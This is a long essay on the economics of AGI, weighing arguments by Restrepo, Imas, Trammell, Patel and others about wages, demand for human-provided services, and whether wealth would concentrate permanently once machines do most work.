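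The guarantee covers only the average, so someone whose rare skill used to earn $200,000 could end up with far less. The guarantee is also relative to an economy with no compute at all, and Thompson and colleagues consider the gains to workers "much less assured" if the starting point is today's partly automated economy. They cite Autor and Thompson's finding that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of people's jobs.

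To produce what they produce now, workers in the zone would have to take their share of today's computers with them. The rest of the economy would then lose those computers' earnings as well as the workers' wages, so the proof guarantees only that wages and computer earnings combined won't fall. Wages alone could fall if better algorithms made computers more valuable.

Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if anything other than compute and human skill is scarce. People in the zone would have to compete with the machines for the land and energy they need. If the land and energy needed for each job cost $20,000 a year more than before, the proof would guarantee an average wage of only $30,000. Barnett's case for very low wages depends on this kind of scarcity.

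Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Even if it didn't, Restrepo argues, wages and rents together would still be higher than before, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". The claim about the total is correct, but although everyone owns their own labour, many people own no land, and a tenant could face lower pay and higher rent at the same time.

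Automation might not raise rents. In the simple economy of *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), it raises the rent on a fixed resource only if people end up spending less in total on automated goods, which leaves them more money to bid for the resource. If people buy so many more of these goods when they get cheaper that their total spending on them rises, the rent falls.

Benzell also objects that investors may put their money into AI instead of tools for people. Wages fall for this reason in Trammell's model, but they can't in Restrepo's, because its only capital is compute. Workers in a no-AGI zone would need tools and buildings as well as land, and would have to pay investors as much as a data centre would. Fradkin, who thinks wages will probably rise anyway, calls the idea that people could simply break away and recreate the old economy "a ridiculous argument".

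Constant returns are also doubtful for consumption. Thompson and colleagues note that the model's production function covers people's satisfaction as well as the goods they buy. As people get richer, they spend more of their income on health care, entertainment and education, get enough of some things, and compete for goods that are valuable because other people don't have them. Doubling all inputs wouldn't double the satisfaction from goods like these.

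### Smooth or jagged?

The path to this economy depends on which resource is scarce. If it is compute, the change is gradual. Suppose AI can do three of an accountant's tasks, but firms have more profitable uses for their compute. As compute grows, they first automate the task that needs the least. Accountants who still do that task have to match the falling cost of the machines, so their pay falls for a while. Once they have all moved to the other two tasks, pay rises again until compute is cheap enough to automate the next one. When firms start to automate the last task, which needs the most compute, the wage already equals the cost of that compute, so it doesn't drop suddenly. Total wages across the economy rise throughout.

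If compute is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, automation comes in sudden jumps, because firms adopt a method as soon as one works. Accountants lose a task overnight, and their pay can jump up or down. When they lose their last task, their pay has to drop, because it included a premium for necessary work that no machine could do. Total wages can also fall suddenly. Restrepo expects inequality to rise sharply on this path, with large but temporary gains for people whose work AI can't yet do. He sees how to help workers share these risks as a central policy question.

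The no-AGI-zone guarantee only keeps wages from falling below what people would earn without any compute, so wages could still collapse, as they do in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, thinks the present looks more like the jagged path. He points to construction workers on data-centre sites, who earn about 32 percent more than those on other sites. This is weak evidence, because a building boom would raise their pay even if AI had replaced nobody. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, because tasks differ greatly in how much compute they need and how quickly algorithms for them improve. Heavy demand for compute in one field could also slow automation elsewhere. Restrepo, who extends the model to science, gives science as an example and thinks it should get priority early on.

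### How far away is the limit?

These results about output and wages describe where the economy ends up, and by Restrepo's figures it may take decades to get close. He estimates that one human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. Eight billion brains would perform roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁸, compared with 10²¹ for all of today's computers. (Lichtenberg mistakenly gives 10¹⁸, a figure for a single brain, as the total for all human brains, which would put today's computers a thousand times ahead.) If AGI arrived tomorrow and needed as much compute as a brain to replace a person, people could still do thousands of times as much work as machines.

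If compute grew at its 1980 to 2007 pace, a thousandfold in 27 years, machines would take about 35 to 60 years to match people, as in the first row of the table. It could happen much sooner, because compute has grown faster since 2007 and a good algorithm may need far less of it than a brain does.

It could also take longer. Thompson and colleagues point out that yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. Graphics chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. But between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, so AI could still progress quickly even if chips improve slowly.

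The outcome ultimately depends on cost. If AI stays more expensive than people at many tasks, firms may not find it worth building the compute to replace them, and compute could stop growing well before the limit. Svanberg and colleagues, cited by Thompson and colleagues, studied tasks that computer vision can already do and estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. That can only be true of tasks where machines start out extremely expensive, since ten halvings cut a cost about a thousandfold.

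*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives another reason for delay. It compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, and argues that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that, in American data, machines have improved at given tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. The gain from automating a task therefore grows over time, but the tasks that people still do limit total output.

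Benzell and Fradkin doubt that a result about infinity reveals much about even the next hundred years. Benzell thinks labour's share of income is more than 90 percent likely to fall a long way within a century of AGI, perhaps to between 5 and 20 percent, but less than 10 percent likely to fall below 1 percent. He sees a 70 percent chance that average real wages will be higher than today, and Fradkin sees a chance of about 80 percent. Reading the paper barely changed either estimate.

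Labour's share of income would remain large over the next few years even if AI advanced very quickly. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The economy then grows by 15 percent a year, but workers receive only 45 percent of income, down from 60 percent, and unemployment among cognitive workers approaches 20 percent. Restrepo's model leaves out such unemployment because it assumes everyone finds work at the going wage. For people working now, a few years without a job could matter much more than labour's share a century from now.

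Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reply to Restrepo in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that "humans will indeed be missed". They argue that somebody has to check what AI systems do and take responsibility for it, and that people have limited time for checking. In their view, using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots. Unchecked work may look valuable when it is not.

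In Restrepo's terms, Catalini and colleagues describe a bottleneck that machines can't take over, so they reject his premise that machines can do everything. They could be right for as long as AI systems make mistakes that other AI systems miss. If machines also became reliable checkers, people would keep this work only where law or custom required a human to take the blame.

### Paid but not missed

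Restrepo ends with the meaning of work. Besides an income, a job has given people recognition that their efforts made society better off, and with it the sense that others would miss them if they stopped. He thinks AGI would break this link between work and recognition, even for people who kept their jobs and pay.

Some human work might survive. Fradkin imagines people finding meaning in supplementary work, making music and art for one another while machines explore space and cure cancer. Patients would miss a therapist who stopped working even if national income didn't change. Thompson and colleagues add that people whose basic needs are met may want to work for the sake of creating or learning, and full automation would frustrate that wish unless AI could offer a substitute.

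Restrepo is writing about whether society as a whole would miss us if we stopped working, though, and these reasons only explain why particular people would miss one another. He says that today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working. In the last row of the table, the same change would reduce output from 10,100 to 10,050, or by about half of one percent.

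## Would people pay for work because a human does it?

People already pay extra for some things because a person made or did them, and many would probably continue to after AGI. It is much less certain that they would pay enough to keep wages a large part of the economy. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. The behavioural economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that for many goods it can't, because the human is part of what the customer is buying. He calls these goods and services the relational sector, with examples ranging from hand-stitched suits to nursing. Much of it overlaps with what Restrepo calls supplementary work, which people value but growth doesn't depend on.

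The argument is a chain:

- Automation makes ordinary goods cheaper.
- The same money then buys more, so real incomes rise.
- Richer people don't just buy more of everything. They shift their spending toward different things.
- Some of those things are valuable because of the person behind them, so spending and jobs move to the relational sector.

The second link leaves open whose incomes rise. If wages fall while profits soar, the owners of machines get richer, and the new jobs depend on how those owners spend their money. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that it assumed the gains would reach the whole population. Imas limits the argument to rich countries and is more worried about poorer ones that depend on exporting commodities.

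Imas is a professor at the University of Chicago and, according to Dwarkesh Patel's introduction in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (June 2026), director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind has an interest in the conclusion that jobs will survive, although Imas concedes more to his critics than most optimists do.

### From farms to services

In economics, structural change is the movement of workers and spending between parts of a growing economy. In 1900 about 40 percent of American workers farmed, and today fewer than 2 percent do. Machines let each farmer grow far more, and food became cheap. But people can only eat so much, so they spent a smaller share of their income on food, farming shrank as a share of the economy, and workers moved into factories and later into services.

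Part of the explanation is income elasticity, the percentage by which demand for something grows when income rises by 1 percent. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021), the study Imas relies on most, uses American household surveys to estimate elasticities of 0.37 for farm products, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. It measures income by a household's total spending. A household with 10 percent more to spend therefore buys about 4 percent more farm products but 12 percent more services.

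The other part is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. Suppose a factory worker makes ten shirts a day, a barber gives ten haircuts, and both earn the same. Leaving materials and machines aside, a haircut costs as much as a shirt. If better machines let the factory worker make a hundred shirts a day, the barber's pay has to rise too, or barbers would leave for the factory. A haircut now costs as much as ten shirts, although barbers work no faster. People who still want haircuts spend a larger share of their income on them.

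Imas sees this as good news because expensive human services keep people employed. But the barber got a raise because the factory was hiring. A fully automated factory hires nobody, and its former workers may open barber shops. Barbers' pay would then depend entirely on how much customers wanted a human to cut their hair.

This is why it matters whether incomes or prices caused past structural change. Comin and colleagues fitted a model of demand to postwar data from 39 countries to separate the two effects. They attributed over 75 percent of the movement of jobs between sectors to rising incomes in the 2019 version of their paper, the figure Imas quotes, and over 73 percent in the 2020 version. For farming relative to manufacturing, income explains 98 percent of the movement.

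These are shares of the change the model predicts within countries, and the model fits the decline of farming much better than the rise of services. An earlier study by Timo Boppart, using a different model of demand, found that incomes and prices contributed about equally. Still, the effect of income doesn't seem to weaken as people get richer. Comin and colleagues found similar patterns among American households above and below the median income.

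None of this shows that people want services because humans provide them. Services include banking and phone contracts as well as nursing, and until recently most services needed human workers whether or not customers cared.

Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, measured how much labour goes into what each household buys by linking spending surveys to tables that trace each product back through its suppliers. He found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services, so economic growth should raise labour's share of income. In the United States, this effect offset the replacement of workers by equipment until the early 1980s. Equipment then got cheaper faster, and he finds that the replacement of workers outweighed the shift in spending. Imas can cite the evidence on how the rich spend, while Trammell can cite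 the finding that replacement has been the stronger effect since the early 1980s.

Rising incomes have also increased demand for workers without much education. According to *Income-driven Labor Market Polarization* (Comin, Danieli and Mestieri, 2020), this demand explains 90 percent of the rise in low-skill occupations' share of American wages between 1980 and 2016, and 35 percent of the rise in high-skill occupations' share. The share going to middle-skill occupations fell. If the relational sector grew in the same way, its jobs wouldn't go only to gifted performers, but it might not help a displaced accountant much.

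### Wanting what others can't have

Imas thinks people will keep wanting human-made things because much of human desire is imitative. He takes the idea from the French thinker René Girard, who held that people want things partly because others want them. Imas adds that people want a thing even more if others can't have it. This kind of demand is hard to satisfy, because a person who has enough shirts can always find someone else to outdo.

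Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested the idea on 118 people with a T-shirt made for their laboratory. Each participant wrote down the most they would pay. The experimenter then drew a price at random, and everyone who had offered more bought a shirt at that price, so nobody had a reason to understate or exaggerate. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one to three members of the group from buying. The median offer was $2.50 when everyone could buy and $5 when some people couldn't. The average offer rose by nearly half.

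The shirt was the same in both cases, and there were enough for everyone allowed to buy, so scarcity wasn't a sign of quality. In a second experiment, an auction with 274 people, barring people at random raised bids, but barring those who had said they wanted the shirt least had much less effect. This suggests that part of the shirt's appeal was that people who wanted it couldn't have it. In a later experiment with 100 people and an art print, the median offer rose by 50 percent when participants knew that 40 of them would be excluded at random.

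These results are good evidence that people value exclusivity, but the studies did not involve machines. A company could sell exclusive things that no human had made. In Empiricrafting's podcast interview *Alex Imas*, Imas himself suggested a video-game item that only one player can own. His argument therefore also depends on the claim that people find exclusivity less convincing when it comes from a machine.

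Imas and Graelin Mandel tested this with real bids for art prints, varying how much AI had supposedly contributed and how many copies existed. According to Imas's essay, a sole copy was worth 44 percent more than one of many if a person had made it, but only 21 percent more if AI had. People seemed to think that AI could always produce another copy, whatever the seller promised.

In the June debate, Imas described the comparison as one copy against 500 and said that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints. That doesn't match a gain of 21 percent, unless the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. He also said that people valued the only copy of a human-made print much more than the only copy of an AI print. That comparison is a more direct test of whether people will pay more for human work.

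Other studies, including one described in East Carolina University's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026), also find that people prefer human art. But in experiments reported by Columbia Business School, human-made pictures gained value when people saw them next to pictures labelled as AI-made, and gained none when nobody mentioned AI. If AI pictures are everywhere, buyers can always make that comparison, which may help human artists, provided buyers can tell which pictures are which. Imas lists "provenance certifiers" among the jobs he expects to appear.

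### From art prints to nurses

The art market is far too small to employ everyone machines replace. Interviewed by Lichtenberg for *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* (2026), Imas called artists and performers "red herrings" and pointed instead to nurses, teachers, therapists and baristas. Fields like these already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

Art prints are weak evidence about jobs like nursing and teaching. The 44 percent figure measures what rarity adds, and patients don't value a nurse more because other patients lack one. Some parents may value a place at an exclusive school because other children can't have it, but they hardly value a teacher's help with fractions for that reason. Imas's argument holds for nursing only if people value human attention for its own sake.

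A print buyer also gives up nothing but money by choosing a human artist. A patient who would pay $4 extra for a print made by a person might still prefer a machine to a human nurse if the machine would notice an infection six hours earlier. The patient often isn't the one paying, either. Insurers and governments buy much of the world's nursing and teaching, and they may care more about results and cost than about human company.

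The comparison could also underestimate how much extra people would pay for human care. If people pay extra for a print made by someone they never meet, they might pay far more for a nurse who sits with them when they are frightened, but the evidence from prints can't show whether they would.

Most of the 50 million jobs exist because machines can't yet do them, so they don't settle whether people would pay for work because a human does it. Imas gives the example of a doctor who spends much of the day filling in insurance forms and phoning drug companies. If machines took over those tasks and patients paid more to hear the diagnosis from a person, the job would become relational. But patients would need far fewer doctors unless they wanted longer or more frequent conversations.

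The essay gives the example of Starbucks, which spent years automating its cafés and cutting staff, then decided that this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. The company's chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, but also ceramic cups and comfortable seats, which a robot café could offer too.

Preferences might also change once machines become good company. On *Empiricrafting*, the economist Seth Benzell asked why a rich man would need human admirers if simulated ones could praise him all day. Imas answered that evolution has hardwired people to seek other people's approval. When Benzell suggested that people would therefore always want more love, respect and rank, Imas agreed but called it "my conjecture".

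### The Mongolian economist

Trammell agrees that a taste for human work could, in principle, keep labour's share high. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he shows that the taste needn't even be strong. One of his formulas for a person's satisfaction is

U = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods, and L is the quantity of services that people want from a human. N is the most satisfaction anyone could get from the kinds of machine-made goods on sale, however many they owned. Prices depend on how much satisfaction one more unit gives. L is fixed at 1 because the number of people doesn't grow. Spending then divides as follows.

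| Machine-made goods (K) | Ceiling (N) | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 100 | 1% |

In the second row there are ten times as many machine-made goods, of the same kinds as before. People have nearly all they could want of them, so one more is worth almost nothing and almost all spending goes to human services. In the third row, inventors have also come up with new goods, which raise the amount of machine-made goods people could want tenfold. One more machine-made good is then worth as much as in the first row, and there are ten times as many, so the share of spending on human services collapses. People like human services equally in all three rows. Workers in the third row have fallen far behind but are no poorer, because their pay still buys as many machine-made goods as in the first.

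Imas describes something like the second row, and Trammell expects the third. Trammell imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, where people spend their income on horses, cheese and yurts, and a little on singers. The economist predicts that people will eventually spend nearly everything on songs, because Mongolians will get better at producing the other goods until everyone has plenty, while a song will always take a singer the same time. A thousand years later, Mongolians spend almost nothing on songs. Instead they buy cars, smartphones and other things that no number of horses could replace. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of the economy, and the wages paid there make up less than 0.6 percent.

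Original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales followed the same pattern, falling from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth now. Only the company could make the drink, and it could limit supply to keep the price up, but rivals kept inventing other drinks. Trammell suspects that workers will get about as much protection from being human as the company got from being the only maker of Coke.

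Imas's evidence about the rich has a similar weakness, as Trammell pointed out in a comment under the essay. The rich have spent more than the poor on handmade things since the Dark Ages, and people today are hundreds of times richer than people were then. If income alone determined what people buy, ordinary families would now spend like medieval lords, but they don't, because technology gave them new things to buy as well as more money. So the spending of today's billionaires shows how people would spend a billion dollars on what is sold now, which may differ from how they would spend it on what is sold in 2100.

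Imas argues instead that craftsmen declined because most families were poor and a machine-made shirt met the same need as a tailor's for a fraction of the price. He expects people to return to tailors once machine-made goods cost next to nothing. He also thinks singers and ballerinas are the wrong comparison, since the relational sector includes every job in which customers will pay more to keep a person doing at least part of the work.

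The historical evidence doesn't fully settle which of them is right. Spending on nurses and teachers has grown enormously since the year 1000, which seems to favour Imas, but no machine could do their jobs during that time. The Mongolian example shows that new goods can absorb the spending, but not what happens to workers when nobody needs them to make those goods. The cars and phones that displaced songs took a great deal of human work to make, so people who lost business as singers could earn a living in other ways.

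Trammell also argues that if a service's only advantage is the human providing it, customers have to spend time with that person, which they don't have to do for much of what people produce today. That time becomes more valuable as the alternatives improve. Many people already prefer a driverless Waymo taxi to an Uber with a driver. Trammell thinks rich people who feel this way wouldn't take the Uber even if it were free, just as most people wouldn't go back to riding a slow, bumpy horse. Imas might answer that a friendly barista takes only a minute, but many of his better-paid examples, such as therapists and personal trainers, take an hour.

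### Money that leaves the human economy

A different problem, which Patel raised in the debate, is that people who earn money by serving one another will spend some of it on machine-made goods, but machines won't buy services from people in return. If machines can build and run other machines, the machine side of the economy can keep growing without buying anything from people. Patel asked whether the human side must then keep shrinking as a share of the whole economy.

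Income from the machines would go to their owners, though, who might use it to hire dancers and cooks, so how much reaches workers depends on whether owners spend their profits or reinvest them. Patel's example was Mark Zuckerberg, who pays martial-arts instructors but leaves most of his wealth in Meta, which builds data centres. Building a data centre now employs electricians and engineers, but after full automation it would employ nobody, and workers would receive only what owners spent on human services.

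Imas replied that the return on capital would fall as people got enough of what it produced, leaving owners less reason to save. The great industrialists of the past ended up building libraries. Trammell answered that some people never seem to get enough. They may want to explore space, spread a religion or be the richest, and because they save more than others, they would eventually own most of the wealth. Two people competing to own more could in principle push capital's share of income toward 100 percent. Imas thinks few people are like that, but he said he had nothing to say about a case where wealth was so concentrated that a few exceptions could decide the outcome.

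Even then, the economy wouldn't have to shrink for lack of customers, a fear Imas examined in an earlier essay. That would happen only if the rich reached a hard limit on what they wanted to buy and also didn't invest the rest, which he and Trammell both find implausible. So workers could lose most of their customers even while the economy boomed.

### What nobody has measured

Imas concedes more than summaries of his essay suggest. He writes that labour's share of income "may well shrink", and claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies, so the share won't fall to zero. In the debate he went further, saying that labour's share goes to zero if new machine-made goods arrive fast enough and human services don't multiply in the same way. He also told Lichtenberg that the hopeful version depends on change being slow enough for workers to move. Trammell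 expects the taste for human services to slow the fall in labour's share without reversing it, but allows that "it could go either way".

Economists don't know how demand for most services would respond to a change in price, or how much customers would pay to keep a person involved. "We don't have any data," Imas said in the debate, and he called for a Manhattan Project to collect it. He proposes asking customers about each task. For example, a survey could ask how much more they would pay to have a human doctor explain the diagnosis in a medical visit otherwise handled entirely by machines.

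Such a survey would cost little relative to the stakes, and it could show whether the premium on art prints extends to medicine. It would help less with Trammell's objection because, as Patel pointed out and Imas accepted, nobody can ask people today how much they would spend on machine-made goods that don't exist yet.

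## Would people without capital be shut out for good?

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, December 2025) argues that if wages disappeared, people who owned nothing could start to build wealth only if somebody gave them some, and people who owned a little would probably never catch up with people who owned a lot. The argument is mainly about rank. Someone could live far better than people do today and still be unable to move up.

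### Why Piketty's spiral failed in the past

The argument revives a thesis that most economists rejected when it first appeared. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. The rich save a larger share of their income than the poor and earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, American universities with larger endowments tended to earn more on each dollar, which Piketty attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

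Concentrated ownership of an asset makes incomes very unequal only if that asset earns a large share of all income. Two companies grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, but this hardly affects inequality. Piketty's spiral therefore requires capital's share of income to stay high or rise as the rich accumulate more capital. Whether it does depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

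Suppose capital receives 40 percent of income, the top of its usual historical range in rich countries, and capital per worker then rises tenfold while technology stays the same. In the standard model with a constant elasticity σ, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share is multiplied by

10^((σ − 1)/σ)

The ratio starts at 40 to 60, or 0.67. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.067 and capital's share falls to about 6 percent. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the ratio rises to 2.1 and capital's share rises to about 68 percent. The table also shows how the incomes themselves change.

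| Elasticity | Capital's share afterwards | Total capital income | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.24 times as high | 2.4 times as high |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 times as high | 2.5 times as high |
| 2 | 68% | 5.9 times as high | 1.9 times as high |

In the first row, the owners end up with ten times as much capital but a quarter of their old income. Trammell and Patel compare them to people who own the oases in a desert. Each owner can earn more by digging another oasis, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, water sells for almost nothing and everyone else benefits. Saving by the rich then ends up narrowing the gap between their income and everyone else's. In the last row, wages nearly double but capital income rises almost sixfold, and further saving by the rich would widen the gap even more.

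Almost all the evidence suggests that the past was closer to the first row. Trammell and Patel cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues, which covered 2,419 estimates from 77 studies dating from 1961 to 2017 and found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. In *Piketty's Capital in the 21st Century*, Hassett puts the typical estimate at about 0.6. There are indirect signs too. Technologically advanced countries with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. And if capital could have multiplied without workers, each improvement in technology should have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

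Even the most automated industries have needed people. In Patel's June debate with Imas, Trammell said that only about half of what Americans spend on domestic computers and electronics goes to capital, once labour throughout the supply chain is counted.

Piketty's evidence for a high elasticity came from Britain and France, where capital's share of income dipped in the middle of the 20th century even though capital was scarce relative to output. Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, objected that this inference assumes a constant price of capital, when rising prices were the main cause of the rise in the ratio of capital to income. If house prices double, a country's measured capital goes up even if nobody has built anything. Semieniuk (2017), in *Piketty's Elasticity of Substitution*, similarly objects that Piketty measured wealth instead of capital.

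Piketty was less attached to the assumption than his critics implied. In a reply quoted by Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, he said that an elasticity somewhat above one was the only explanation the standard model allowed, but that this was "certainly not" proof that it was the right one. He also said that robots might make substitution easier in the future. Trammell and Patel in effect turn that aside into their main argument, which is that AGI would push the elasticity far above one and the correction that made Piketty's prediction fail would stop working.

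### Who would start with what

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They first published 0.83 for wealth, then corrected it after the bank UBS withdrew the report that figure came from. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

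If capital's share of income rose to 100 percent and everybody held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

But people hold very different assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, usually all or part of the home they live in. A modest house probably wouldn't give its owners much of a share in the growth, because it does nothing to help produce computers, robots or energy. Most of its value comes from the building and from being near other people, and the land itself is often worth little. The median American house costs about $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

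Few people own many company shares. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 percent of Americans held 54 percent of publicly traded shares and the bottom half held 1 percent, from which Trammell and Patel infer a Gini coefficient well over 0.9. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans had no stock, even through a fund or a pension account. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports that the share of families with none had risen to 44 percent by 2025.

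The rich have gained most from the rise in share prices over the last few years. The top 1 percent of U.S. households hold 32.5 percent of household wealth, the highest share in Federal Reserve records going back to 1989, and the bottom half holds 2.3 percent, according to Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026). International Business Times' *Key Takeaways From The Fed's 2025 Survey Of Consumer Finances* (2026) reports that median wealth fell by 6 percent between 2022 and 2025 among the bottom fifth of earners and rose by 31 percent among the top tenth. This isn't yet Piketty's spiral, because share prices can explain most of it and the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) finds that income inequality fell slightly over the same three years. Most families still live mainly on wages, so a boom in shares affects their wealth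 rank more than their income.

### How positions could freeze

Without wages, families can build wealth only from returns on what they already own. Suppose investments in machines return 20 percent a year after inflation, and there are no taxes, gifts or jobs. The table shows four families' wealth over 50 years, using invented amounts.

| Starting wealth | Part of the return reinvested | Spending in the first year | Wealth after 50 years | Yearly spending by then |
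|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | none | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $10,000 | half | $1,000 | $1.2 million | $117,000 |
| $10 million | half | $1 million | $1.2 billion | $117 million |
| $10 million | three quarters | $500,000 | $10.8 billion | $542 million |

The second and third families behave identically, but the third stays a thousand times richer for ever. Trammell and Patel think that even if everyone saved the same fraction and earned the same return, income inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. If saving rates differ, inequality keeps rising. The fourth family starts with the same wealth as the third and ends up nine times as rich as the third.

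The rich have tended to save more than the poor, for reasons economists still debate. Like Trammell's owners who never get enough, the biggest savers end up with most of the wealth, whatever their reasons for saving. In the past, their saving would have lowered returns on capital and raised wages. After full automation, it would have little or no effect on either.

Attitudes to risk would also matter. Cautious investors' wealth grows slowly, and reckless investors eventually go bust. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much risk to take to make wealth grow fastest in the long run. In a simple model, people who roughly follow it end up with nearly all the wealth. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who starts far behind to take much bigger risks than the rule recommends. They say such a person will probably go bust, but has no other hope of catching up.

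Large investors may also get better returns than small ones. Much of each year's growth comes from small companies that expand very quickly, and while those companies are private, only founders, early employees and big investors can own them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise to the growing importance of technology that outsiders can't easily value. A billion-dollar fund can send experts to inspect an unproven invention, but someone with $5,000 to invest can't, and if the company published the details, its rivals could copy them. Trammell and Patel also expect companies to have less reason to go public in a very unequal world, because ordinary people would have so little money to invest.

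This part of the argument has weakened since they wrote it. Their example was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which the sultan of Oman could invest in but ordinary savers couldn't. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which began trading on the stock market in June 2026. By then Trammell was less worried. He said in the debate that, excluding tiny firms, private companies made up well under a fifth of the American market, and that AI might make it cheaper to meet the disclosure rules that keep companies private. He guessed that investing in the whole economy would keep getting easier.

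Still, The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026) reports that the listing made Musk the world's first trillionaire, so small investors could buy shares only after the company had produced an enormous fortune. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the wealth of the top 0.1 percent of Americans has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1 percent has grown by 68 percent. Better access to private companies might be one cause of this gap, but large stakes in a few successful public companies would produce the same pattern.

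New companies have also limited how much new wealth goes to people who are already rich, because founders and early employees keep part of what they build. Trammell and Patel expect this to end once AI systems found the companies, since whoever owned those systems would also collect the founder's share.

Old fortunes have also faded because their owners lost or spent them. Patel said in the debate that the Rockefellers' descendants don't control everything partly because it was very hard to make a fortune grow as fast as the economy before there were index funds, which hold a slice of every company in a market. Heirs who didn't own shares in the few companies that produced most of the growth fell behind. Others squandered the money or left it to foundations that gave it away. After full automation, good investment advice would be available to anyone who could pay for it, and a family that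 spent its capital could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more people to use trusts that let heirs spend the income but not the principal. American foundations have to pay out 5 percent of their assets a year, but they would still grow if returns were many times that.

For everyone else, one generation's savings usually benefit the next through wages. Young people save part of their pay, and by the time they retire, that capital makes the next generation more productive and raises its pay. If machines did all the work, a child's eventual wealth would depend on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on, with talent and upbringing making very little difference.

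Heirs might also have to wait a long time. Trammell and Patel suggest that if people lived much longer, someone could spend most of their life with a tiny fraction of the wealth they would have in their last few decades. Older Americans already have more wealth than younger ones. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that the youngest families lost wealth between 2022 and 2025, while the stock market made older ones richer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks medicine would probably end ageing altogether in such a world. In that case, there might be no inheritances.

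### Why poor countries would stop catching up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Rich countries have to invent new technology to grow, but many people in poor countries produce little only because they lack equipment and know-how. If a poor country can import both, its output rises quickly. This is hard in practice because it takes schools and institutions as well as machines, but the potential for fast growth gives investors a reason to try.

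If machines didn't need workers, a large workforce would no longer attract investment in machines, a point Trammell and Patel credit to Korinek and Stiglitz. To a first approximation, each country's income per person would stay in proportion to the capital per person it started with. A country that started with a twentieth of America's capital per person would stay at about a twentieth of America's income per person.

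Some countries could still attract investment with energy or minerals, as the Gulf states now attract American data centres. However, natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income. Even if the poorest countries owned all of them, their share of world income would probably not exceed 5 percent for a long time. In fact they own much less, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

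In the debate, Trammell advised countries outside the AI supply chain to buy into it soon, either through a state investment fund or by helping citizens buy shares. He would put this ahead of retraining workers because AI might arrive quickly, but would do some of both in case AGI takes a long time. Patel doubted that retraining would help much, because a bad education system is often one of the reasons a country is poor.

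Whether buying shares would work depends on where the profits go. Imas contrasted electricity, whose benefits went mostly to the people and businesses that used it, with social media, whose profits went to the platforms. If AI is like electricity, and freely available models stay only months behind the best, Nigeria could buy an ordinary index fund and use the models at home. Imas also mentioned that poor countries sometimes skip a stage of development, as Nigeria did with mobile banking, which is much more common there than in Germany. If instead a few companies keep most of the profits, as with social media, a poor country would have to pick those companies in advance.

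Free models would surely help people in poor countries to live better, but I doubt they would restart the catching up.

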